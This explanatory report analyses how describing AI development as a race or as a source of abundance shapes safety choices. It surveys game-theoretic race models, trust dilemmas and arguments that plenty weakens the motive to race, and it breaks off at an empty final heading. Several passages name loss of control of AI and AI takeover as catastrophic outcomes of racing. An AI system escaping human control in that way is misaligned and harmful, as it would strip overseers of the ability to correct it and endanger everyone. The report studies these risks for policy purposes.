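# How describing AI development as a race or as a source of abundance affects engagement with AI safety

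## The two framings and the ways they could affect AI safety

Politicians, company heads and commentators tend to describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in one of two ways when they argue about how fast it should advance. Some call it a race that a country or company must win because coming second would be a serious loss. Others call it a source of abundance that will bring cheap goods, new cures and eventually an economy in which everyone has enough. Some use both descriptions in the same speech.

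AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them, they fail, or they pursue goals nobody meant to give them. Much of this effort takes time. Developers have to test a model before release, and governments have to write and enforce rules. Rival states that want limits have to agree on them and then check that the other side complies. A description of AI development that makes a month's delay look like a defeat, or like a month of needless deaths, could change how willing people are to accept the delay.

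### Frames and framing effects

A frame is a way of describing something that highlights some of its features over others. A framing effect occurs when a different description of the same facts changes people's opinions or behaviour.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of frame, which *Equivalence and emphasis frames* separates by whether the alternative versions are logically equivalent. An equivalence frame restates one fact, usually a number, in different words. For example, "the model refuses 97 of 100 dangerous requests" and "the model complies with three of 100 dangerous requests" describe the same behavior. Anyone who likes the model better after reading the first description is responding only to the wording. An emphasis frame directs attention to one aspect of a subject rather than another, so two emphasis frames do not carry the same information.

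Race and abundance are emphasis frames, meaning that they stress different claims, such as "China's laboratories are close behind" and "AI could cure most cancers", which could both be true. This makes their effects harder to interpret, because a speech about a race nearly always contains assertions that are new to some listeners, for example that a rival is six months behind. A listener who then wants faster development may simply have believed the news, which is ordinary persuasion rather than a framing effect in the strict sense. A clean test would give everyone the same facts and vary only which ones the text emphasizes. Real speeches and advertisements seldom differ only in emphasis.

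### Versions of the race

In the military version, AI is a source of national power and the rivals are states. Vladimir Putin said in September 2017 that the nation that leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". The political scientist Michael Horowitz cited this remark in a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power.

In the commercial version of the race, firms compete for a market. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "The race starts today" in February 2023, when the company added a chatbot to its search engine. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the military and corporate races separately but traces both to the pressure that nations and companies feel to build and deploy AI quickly to secure their positions and survive.

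A third version of the race has a finish line, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set out the reasoning behind such proposals in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. AI systems could help engineer their successors, which would be better at engineering the next ones, until the process produced superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A country that got there first might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the narrative that whoever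 gets to something like AGI first wins has taken hold among many American policymakers and think tanks.

Countries also race to spread their technology, each trying to get more of the world to depend on it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety and attacked burdensome regulation. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, he also presented the United States as the partner of choice. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 made exporting American AI a policy goal.

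The versions of the race have different implications for safety. A country that wants foreign customers may gain from a reputation for reliable systems, as an aircraft maker does. In a commercial race the runner-up usually survives, and a contributor to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that AI products show few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market. A three-month delay caused by a rule could mean losing everything only in the race to AGI, and only if the premises of that race hold. Speakers often don't specify which race they mean. Donald Trump's 2026 line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, would fit any of them.

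### Versions of abundance

The venture capitalist Albert Wenger, on his blog Continuations, defines abundance as "meeting human needs and wants". He distinguishes it from sufficiency, when humanity has the means to meet its needs, even if it hasn't yet worked out how. Abundance is much harder to reach because wants may have no limit. Public promises range from sufficiency to abundance.

The most modest promise of abundance is cures and faster growth. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested in an October 2024 essay that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. A more ambitious promise is universal high income, the phrase Elon Musk used in November 2023 for a world in which AI does the work and everyone still lives well. The most ambitious is post-scarcity, where goods are so plentiful that people have little reason to compete for them.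 Rendall and colleagues cite an August 2024 essay by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, for the idea that scarcity might largely disappear as a cause of conflict. In the same footnote, they cite a paper by Jens Jørund Tyssedal whose title calls abundance a mirage and denies that AI can end scarcity.

The promise of cures encourages people to count the lives lost to each year of delay. A promise of high incomes for all depends on politics as much as on technology, because someone has to distribute the money. Wenger expects the gains from growth to go increasingly to the owners of capital unless governments adopt measures such as a basic income. Post-scarcity is a vaguer and more distant promise, and it is most relevant to relations between states, since countries with plenty might have less to fight over.

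A text can also combine the two framings by presenting abundance as the prize for winning a race. Amodei's essay, for example, promises cures for disease and urges democracies to secure a lead over autocracies. A reader who changes her mind after reading such a text could be responding to either framing.

### Race talk and real races

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual competitive race, and most later discussion rests on that distinction. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at the University of Cambridge, warned of corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. They wrote that the race rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, as industry research groups competed for a small pool of talented researchers and China announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. They also asked how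 the research community could respond, and whether a different framing of AI development could encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

Describing AI development as a race could do harm even if there is no race, because people act on what they believe. For example, the head of a laboratory might shorten her own safety tests because she is convinced that a competitor is about to release a similar model, whether or not that model exists. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) uses this kind of reasoning to reach the sweeping conclusion that a race makes precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". That may be right, but the remedies differ. Speakers can choose better words if the words are causing the harm, but if the incentives are real, they will remain whatever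 words are used, and the parties will need binding rules or agreements that they can verify.

The term "race structure" refers to the real incentives that reward being first, whether or not anyone calls the situation a race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how these incentives can work among companies. One firm reduces its safety testing to release sooner, and its competitors do the same to keep their places. All of them end up spending less on safety than they would like, while their order stays roughly the same.

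The extent to which the United States and China are in an AI race is disputed. In a talk in *AGI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed many separate competitions with different and changing leaders, and described AGI as speculative. His slides added that "Beliefs matter", because a different kind of race might begin once AGI seemed imminent and people doubted that there was room for many winners. He later wrote more bluntly, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world through AI started as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. He said that the stronger forms of this story come almost entirely from the West, and that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

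His own slides include a line of Chinese policy about building "China's first-mover advantage" in AI, which could count against this. But a government can want an early lead in an industry without believing that there is an endpoint at which someone wins. Rendall and colleagues (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it to start.

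That warning concerns how describing AI development as a race can strengthen the incentives to race. If one government announces that it is racing, the other has more reason to race too. Verity Harding, formerly head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, calls the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in remarks reported in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She led the essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026).

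Circumstances can also affect which framing people use. Competitive pressure makes people talk about races, and a company that would profit from lighter regulation has a motive to do so whether or not it feels that pressure. So when a government speaks of a race and drops a safety rule, the speech may have caused the decision, but it may equally have justified a decision made for other reasons, or a rival's progress may have prompted both. Abundance raises the same difficulty, because a patient who would get a drug sooner has a reason to oppose delay even if she has never heard AI described as a source of abundance.

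### Rival predictions

Each framing has a plausible route to more engagement with AI safety and a plausible route to less. The main candidates are these.

- Race talk cuts safety effort. Developers hurry, and officials come to see regulation as a handicap. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the political form of this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds three assumptions inside it: that a technological lead lasts, that rules slow developers down, and that the extra speed buys more security than the rules would have. He rejects all of them. A listener who hears only that the country must win may never notice that they are there. Race talk could also spoil co-operation abroad, a charge that He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, found among the narrative's critics.

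- Race talk makes AI look dangerous enough to govern. A technology that could hand one state control over all the others is plainly not ordinary software. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind racing to superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous, because it raises the risks of great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. They see a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. If they are right, much depends on whether race talk teaches people to fear the technology or to distrust the rival.

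- Abundance talk breeds complacency. Wenger's complaint is that the AI abundance narrative brings in AI as a *deus ex machina* and avoids questions of power, including the power of the machines themselves. It takes for granted that engineers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. An audience that pictures only the destination may see no reason to ask about the journey.

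- Abundance talk makes delay look costly. If superintelligence leads to plenty, Wenger reports its proponents as reasoning, then of course humanity should get there as fast as possible. This differs from complacency, since someone can accept that the risk is real and still think that waiting costs more.

- Abundance talk gives people something to protect and share. People with a splendid future ahead of them have more to lose from a catastrophe, and may be more willing to wait for it. Rivals who expect enough for everyone have less reason to grab. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 slides imagine an ideal AGI project as a global venture, safe and controlled, whose participants are convinced that its benefits will reach the whole world. The effect would presumably depend on that conviction. Wenger notes that others hear the promise of abundance as a cynical ploy to raise a few companies' share prices,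 and people who hear it that way are unlikely to become more patient or more generous.

Several of these could hold at once, for different audiences or even in one person.

### What counts as engagement

The two framings could affect concern about AI risk, support for safety rules, acceptance of delay or cost, and cooperation between companies, states or researchers. These outcomes may change in different directions. Someone who has just heard that a hostile power may build superintelligence first could become more worried about AI but less willing to slow down. People may also support some rules and oppose others. A voter who sees AI development as a race might favour strict controls on chip exports because they hold the rival back, but oppose mandatory testing at home because it holds back her own side. A survey question about "regulating AI" would not distinguish between these opinions.

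Each outcome also takes a different form depending on who is responding. A member of the public can answer a question or sign a petition with almost no effort or risk. For a legislator, accepting delay means casting a vote that an opponent may use against them, and for a researcher it can mean holding back a result or leaving a job.

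## Formal models of how believing in a race changes safety choices

A formal model of a race specifies the competitors, the choices open to each and how much each values every outcome. The modeller then works out what the competitors would do if each rationally pursued its own interests. The models in this section include beliefs that a speech could change, such as how bad it would be to come second, how close a rival is, or what the other side will do, though they do not represent speeches or headlines themselves. The models can therefore help identify which kinds of race talk could alter behaviour.

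### The basic model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be powerful enough to transform the world. The race has five steps.

1. Chance gives each team a capability, a number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
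2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing one.
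5. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting. A team that abandons every precaution gains one point, which is a large advantage if capabilities run from 0 to 0.5 and a very small one if they run from 0 to 20.

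Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice. They suggest that teams might drift towards it, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The authors thought this close to the real state of AI research, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e, so the expected gain is d × s × e/µ. But with n teams, this one had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected cost of that is d/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost,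 which happens at

s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With five teams and µ at 1, if enmity is 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, although the technology and the number of rivals are the same. Race framing describes coming second as a serious loss, so a team that accepted this framing would act as if enmity were higher and take fewer precautions.

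However, e is the ratio of what a team loses by coming second to what it loses in a disaster. If a team would lose 5 by coming second and 10 in a disaster, e is 0.5. If the team comes to believe it would lose 50 in a disaster, e falls to 0.1, and five teams that all believed this would choose full safety. A speech that makes both defeat and the technology sound terrible could therefore raise or lower safety, depending on which fear grows more.

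Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. If each knows only its own capability, strong teams take more precautions and weak ones gamble. With two teams at full enmity, for instance, each sets its safety level at half its capability. If everyone knows every capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader sets its safety level at that gap divided by e, because the second team would then gain too little from overtaking to justify the extra danger. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

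| Situation | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a result the paper calls counter-intuitive. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's other parameters. When teams know only their own, a winner that takes risks must be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is public, one close rival is enough to make the leader take fewer safety precautions.

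Extra teams usually raise the chance of disaster, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With enmity at 0.5 and µ (the importance of capability) at 5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

"The rival is only months behind" is a claim about the gap between the leader and its rival. At full enmity, a leader who believes the gap is 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one who believes it is 0.2 chooses 0.2. Exaggerating a rival's progress would therefore reduce safety even if hostility stayed the same, and an accurate report of a large lead would increase safety.

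### What rivals know about each other

In the basic model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states developing a dangerous military technology, so a higher score only improves a state's odds of winning. The size of the improvement depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and an 88% chance if it is 10.

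Emery-Xu and colleagues' main result is that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners makes sense only if a small lead is likely to determine the winner. They also qualify the earlier finding about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut their precautions drastically. At low and moderate decisiveness the first effect is larger, so openness is safer than secrecy. At high decisiveness the second effect is larger, and secrecy is safer. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, the switch happens when decisiveness reaches 6. They also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the eventual loser's work can cause a disaster too, because each state then controls only part of the risk and has less reason to reduce it.

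Race talk can also affect safety by presenting AI development as highly decisive, meaning that whoever crosses the finish line first wins for good. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states are likely to believe this when they expect research to move fast or feel certain about the key technical facts. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American government could forecast roughly when it would have a bomb. It spent enormous sums on the project and eventually went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany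 would fail to build one.

The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s to show what a false belief can do. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead, and the United States responded by building faster. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The episode illustrates how a boast can backfire, but it isn't a clean test of the model, because much of the build-up meant making more of an existing weapon, which the paper treats as a different kind of arms race from a race to invent one.

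Such mistakes are easier to make about AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about who leads, so an official's account of the gap may carry more weight than it would if anyone could check it against satellite photographs.

### How near the finish line is

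In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied how the length of the race matters. They simulated a population of 100 developers who compete in pairs. Reaching AI supremacy in a field takes a certain number of steps, each bringing a small benefit, with a large prize at the end. Safe developers give up some of their earnings at every step. Unsafe ones keep those earnings and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and an inspector may catch them and cancel their earnings for that step. Some developers are always safe, some are never safe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Over time, developers tend to imitate the strategies that earn the most.

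In a short race, the final prize is much larger than the benefits along the way, and unsafe developers come to dominate unless a setback is very likely. In a long race, those smaller benefits count for more, and the safe developers and the copiers do better.

For short races, Han and colleagues derived two thresholds for the risk of a setback, which are 33% and 78% if unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Developers choose what is best for them as a group when the risk is below 33%, where that means being unsafe, or above 78%, where it means being safe. In between, they would all gain from safety, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. The general formulas for the thresholds are 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), where v is an unsafe developer's speed relative to a safe one's. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in the middle range, changes nothing above it and may do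 harm below it.

In that last conclusion, welfare means the average payoff among the developers, so a fast, risky race that is good for them might still be bad for everyone else. The paper does report similar results when the racers share the damage from a setback.

In Han and colleagues' model, developers copy whoever is doing well, without estimating when the race will end. Real developers have to guess, and a company head who hears that AGI is two years away may act as if the race is short even if it is long. Predictions of an early finish could therefore reduce safety without mentioning a rival.

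### Competing companies

In the most recent of these models, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that being first to AGI is enormously valuable and that an unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, AGI arrives sooner and catastrophe becomes more likely.

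The model also has a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In an account of the work from the authors' own school, UChicago Harris (2026), Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so staying out gives no protection, while taking part gives it at least a chance of winning. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it also makes doom more likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

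In this model, warnings about AI would not be enough to slow anyone down, because the firms already know that racing is bad for them on balance and do it anyway. If one firm could credibly commit to slowing down, its rivals would slow down too, and all of them could be better off. The authors think this may explain why company heads ask for regulation while spending billions on development, since rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure on each firm. But a company might also ask for rules because it expects them to burden smaller competitors, or because it gives up nothing by asking.

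### When race talk fulfils itself

A small example shows when a belief about a rival changes what a side should do. Two sides each choose to be Careful or Fast without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Fast | 3 | 2 |

In this trust dilemma, each side would rather be Careful if the other is Careful and Fast if the other is Fast. If the chance that the rival is Careful is q, then Careful is worth 4q on average and Fast is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. Careful is better only if q is above 2/3.

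Suppose officials on one side think there is an 80% chance that the rival will be Careful. Their expected payoff is 3.2 from Careful and 2.8 from Fast, so they choose Careful. Then speeches and articles about the rival's determination to win lower their estimate to 60%. Their expected payoff is now 2.4 from Careful and 2.6 from Fast, so they switch to Fast, even though the rival has done nothing and the payoffs for each outcome are the same as before.

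The belief can now become self-fulfilling. The rival sees the first side speed up, lowers its own estimate and goes Fast as well. Both sides end up with 2 instead of 4, and the people who warned that the rival was racing appear to have been right.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make this argument about the United States and China. They write that a country that races persuades its opponent that it must race too to protect itself, and makes the opponent more likely to conclude, falsely, that mutual restraint won't work. They did not think a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers were still moving between leading laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many of the best models. *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further, arguing that the story of a national contest for superintelligence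 helps to create a dangerous world more than it describes one.

In the same example, race talk changes the officials' decision only if it moves their estimate of the probability that the rival is Careful across 2/3. If they start out 95% sure and the speeches lower this to 75%, they stay Careful. If they start at 50%, they choose Fast with or without the speeches.

If the payoff for being Fast against a Careful rival rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Fast is now the better choice whatever the rival does, yielding 5 rather than Careful's 4 against a Careful rival, and 2 rather than 0 against a Fast one. Even a player certain that the rival will be Careful does better by being Fast, so neither reassurance nor alarm about the rival's intentions changes the best choice.

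Race talk could still affect choices by changing the payoffs that people have in mind. Officials who start with the first table and then become convinced that winning is worth 5 will behave as if they faced a prisoner's dilemma, and evidence that the rival will be Careful will no longer change their choice. Talk about danger could have the opposite effect. If officials come to think that a race between two Fast sides is worth only 1, because it might end in war or a loss of control, then Careful is better whenever q is above 1/2, so they would stay Careful at 60%. A speech that warned of both a determined rival and a disastrous race might therefore leave the decision unchanged.

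A promise to be Careful is also harder to believe than a threat to be Fast. A side that intends to be Fast still does better if its rival is Careful, getting 3 rather than 2, so it would promise to be Careful whatever it intended, and a sensible rival would discount the promise. A side that intends to be Careful gains nothing by announcing that it will be Fast, so that announcement is more convincing. Politicians complicate this because they often talk about races to appeal to voters or donors at home, and a foreign government may take them at their word.

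The claim that talk has no effect in a prisoner's dilemma also assumes that players have only two choices. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every team is already racing and chooses how many precautions to take. Believing that second place is intolerable reduces safety in this model without changing whether any team races.

### Which game the United States and China face

Some people think that a rival will race whatever anyone says. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that China was still a serious contender. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that the free world's survival was at stake. He thought an arms-control agreement would be unstable because a side that broke it might gain a permanent lead. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes a 2026 argument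 by Hunter Ash that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. In his view, a country that has lost the race to superintelligence cannot build its own in retaliation, so fear of retaliation won't deter anyone, and there is "no pause button".

The post that quotes him replies with a simple calculation, which assumes that the rival pauses. A country that also pauses has a payoff of zero. If it builds superintelligence alone, it may win or it may cause doom. Building is the worse choice when the chance of doom multiplied by how bad doom is exceeds the chance of success multiplied by how good winning is. If doom is as bad as winning is good, pausing is better only when the chance of doom is above 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. Above the threshold, the game is a trust dilemma. The calculation doesn't include how bad it would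 be to lose the race, because the rival has stopped. A commenter reasonably objected to the numbers that a leader who hopes superintelligence would save him from ageing and death may value winning very highly.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, derive a similar dividing line. Each of two countries develops AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

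(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

where A is the value of being first, B is the value of being second, x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still beats an accelerating rival, and c is the cost of the extra risk to both countries. Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. Accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If the extra risk costs less than 1.6, both countries accelerate. If it costs more, both accelerating and both holding back are stable outcomes.

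In either case, a country accelerates if it expects its rival to. This follows from the assumption that a single accelerating country imposes the whole cost c on both. A country that holds back alone therefore lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to maintain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because ordinary returns from AI then matter more and a country that abandons restraint can expect punishment later. This agrees with Han and colleagues' result about long races, although the two models work quite differently. Announcing that AGI is imminent could therefore weaken an agreement by persuading each side that there will be no later rounds.

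Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. They first lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risk of several catastrophes, including a takeover by AI, misuse by whoever controls it and a preventive war. Solving technical alignment would address only the first of these. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the leader might not gain lasting dominance if a rival stole its models or sabotaged its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

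That is true only in the strict sense. On these numbers, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not, and a country whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race, so the numbers alone don't support restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that their figures only rank the outcomes, and in a footnote they allow that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would favour restraint more strongly. Their main point is that a country can influence whether its rival races, by deterring it or co-operating with it. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they consider that situation unrealistic.

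Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a loss of control would have to be before a pause served a state's own interests. Two states each race or pause. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure the authors base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Depending on the numbers, the states end up in one of four situations:

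- *Preemption*, in which both race.
- *Trust*, in which each pauses if it expects the other to.
- *Safe harmony*, in which each pauses whatever the other does.
- *Subversion*, in which the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up.

The model's formulas give two thresholds for a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, with little uncertainty about how capability turns into victory. Both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. In between, they face a trust dilemma. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, and a smaller prize for winning also lowers them. If leaders believed speeches insisting that superintelligence is certain to come and that the winner will take everything, a pause would therefore be harder to justify.

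The word "pause" is slightly misleading here, because in the formulas a state that pauses can still win, and when both pause, one of them eventually gets superintelligence safely. A long ban that left everyone without it would be worth less to both. Roussel and colleagues also argue that leaders increasingly see loss of control as damaging, but their examples of government action date from 2023 and 2024, before JD Vance's speech in Paris and the American AI Action Plan. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds more cautiously that adding cumulative risks to a series of such games could create conditions for co-operation.

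In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman call the contest a trust dilemma and argue that the more a state prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, the less certain it has to be that its rival is complying. With payoffs like those they use for illustration (10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone), a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Inspection could therefore be far from perfect and still be adequate. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easier to monitor than AI in general, since it would need very large data centres and would not yet be part of the ordinary economy. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

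Another example in the same paper leads to almost the opposite answer. In this example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It therefore goes ahead, and would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back. The required level of trust was 11% in the earlier example. It is higher here because the United States sees little danger in a race it is about to win and thinks nothing could be worse than coming second.

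Most of the disagreement over which game describes the race stems from these estimates. Researchers who see a trust dilemma assume that a race could easily end in catastrophe and that second place is survivable, or at least less bad. Those who see a prisoner's dilemma assume that the danger is modest or that losing would be fatal. Nobody can check these assumptions yet. Katzke and Futerman's argument that the case for racing also implies great danger doesn't settle the disagreement, because someone who is confident that engineers can control superintelligence could expect it to overpower every army on earth and still prefer to race. Whether the payoffs once favoured trust also matters little if a rival government has already decided to race.

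### What the models leave out about people

The numbers in these models are illustrative. Nobody has measured how bad the leaders of the United States or China think coming second would be compared with losing control of AI, or how likely they think it is that the other side will hold back. The models can therefore show that race talk might change a decision, but not that it ever has. The step from 80% to 60% in the Careful/Fast example is also an assumption, and a real audience might barely change its mind or might trust the speaker less.

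Most of the models also treat each competitor as a single rational decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the benefits and risks the same way. Roussel and colleagues note that a country's policy comes from many people with their own aims, and that a party facing an election may prefer short-term decisions that harm the country in the long run. A president could privately believe that the rival is cautious and still talk about a race because such talk is popular.

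People may not choose as these models predict. Some would refuse to release an unsafe system because they think it is wrong, and others would speed up out of pride even if they expected to end up worse off. Before researchers can add such motives to a model, they have to identify them and learn how strong they are by watching people make choices, as they have done in a laboratory version of an AI race.

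The models apply least to the public. A voter who hears that her country is in a race doesn't choose a safety level, and no rival responds to what she does. Her opinions about AI rules may have little to do with what she expects China to do next.

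## Theoretical arguments about abundance, sharing and haste

In several of the models above, a more valuable prize makes racing more attractive. But with abundance, a prize can grow much larger without becoming much more valuable to the winner. People who could satisfy nearly all their wants with half of AI's benefits have little reason to gamble for the other half. The promise of abundance can also justify haste, however, because delay seems to mean going without those benefits for longer.

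### Why plenty could make racing foolish

The argument rests on diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra unit of something tends to add less to a person's well-being than the one before. Eric Drexler made the argument in a 2018 talk and again in a 2024 essay, both titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. If two rivals are dividing the world's resources and the total grows by 50%, each still has a strong reason to grab most of it. If the total grows 1,000-fold, taking 90% rather than 50% adds little to an already enormous gain, and trying to take it could start a war that destroys everything.

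Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, supply the premises for the argument that abundance weakens the motive to race, though they don't draw that conclusion. They point out that nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, so most people would benefit from an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the gains. They think the same applies to power, since most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

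They also calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold (about six doublings), 5% of its output would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. In their view, a sufficiently rich state could give the whole world an excellent standard of living for 0.1% of its income. Whether the state gave anything would then matter far more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%.

A simple calculation can illustrate how abundance could change a rival's choice. Suppose the rival can either share a prize equally or race for all of it, with a 60% chance of winning everything and otherwise getting nothing. It values an amount x at 1 − exp(−x/20), which rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1, when nearly all its wants are satisfied.

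| Size of the prize | Value of sharing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.6 × 0.39 = 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.60 |

The side should race for the small prize and share the large one, even though its odds of winning are the same in both cases. Sharing becomes the better choice when the prize reaches about 16. A risk that the race itself ends in disaster would make sharing even more attractive.

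### When the size of the prize makes no difference

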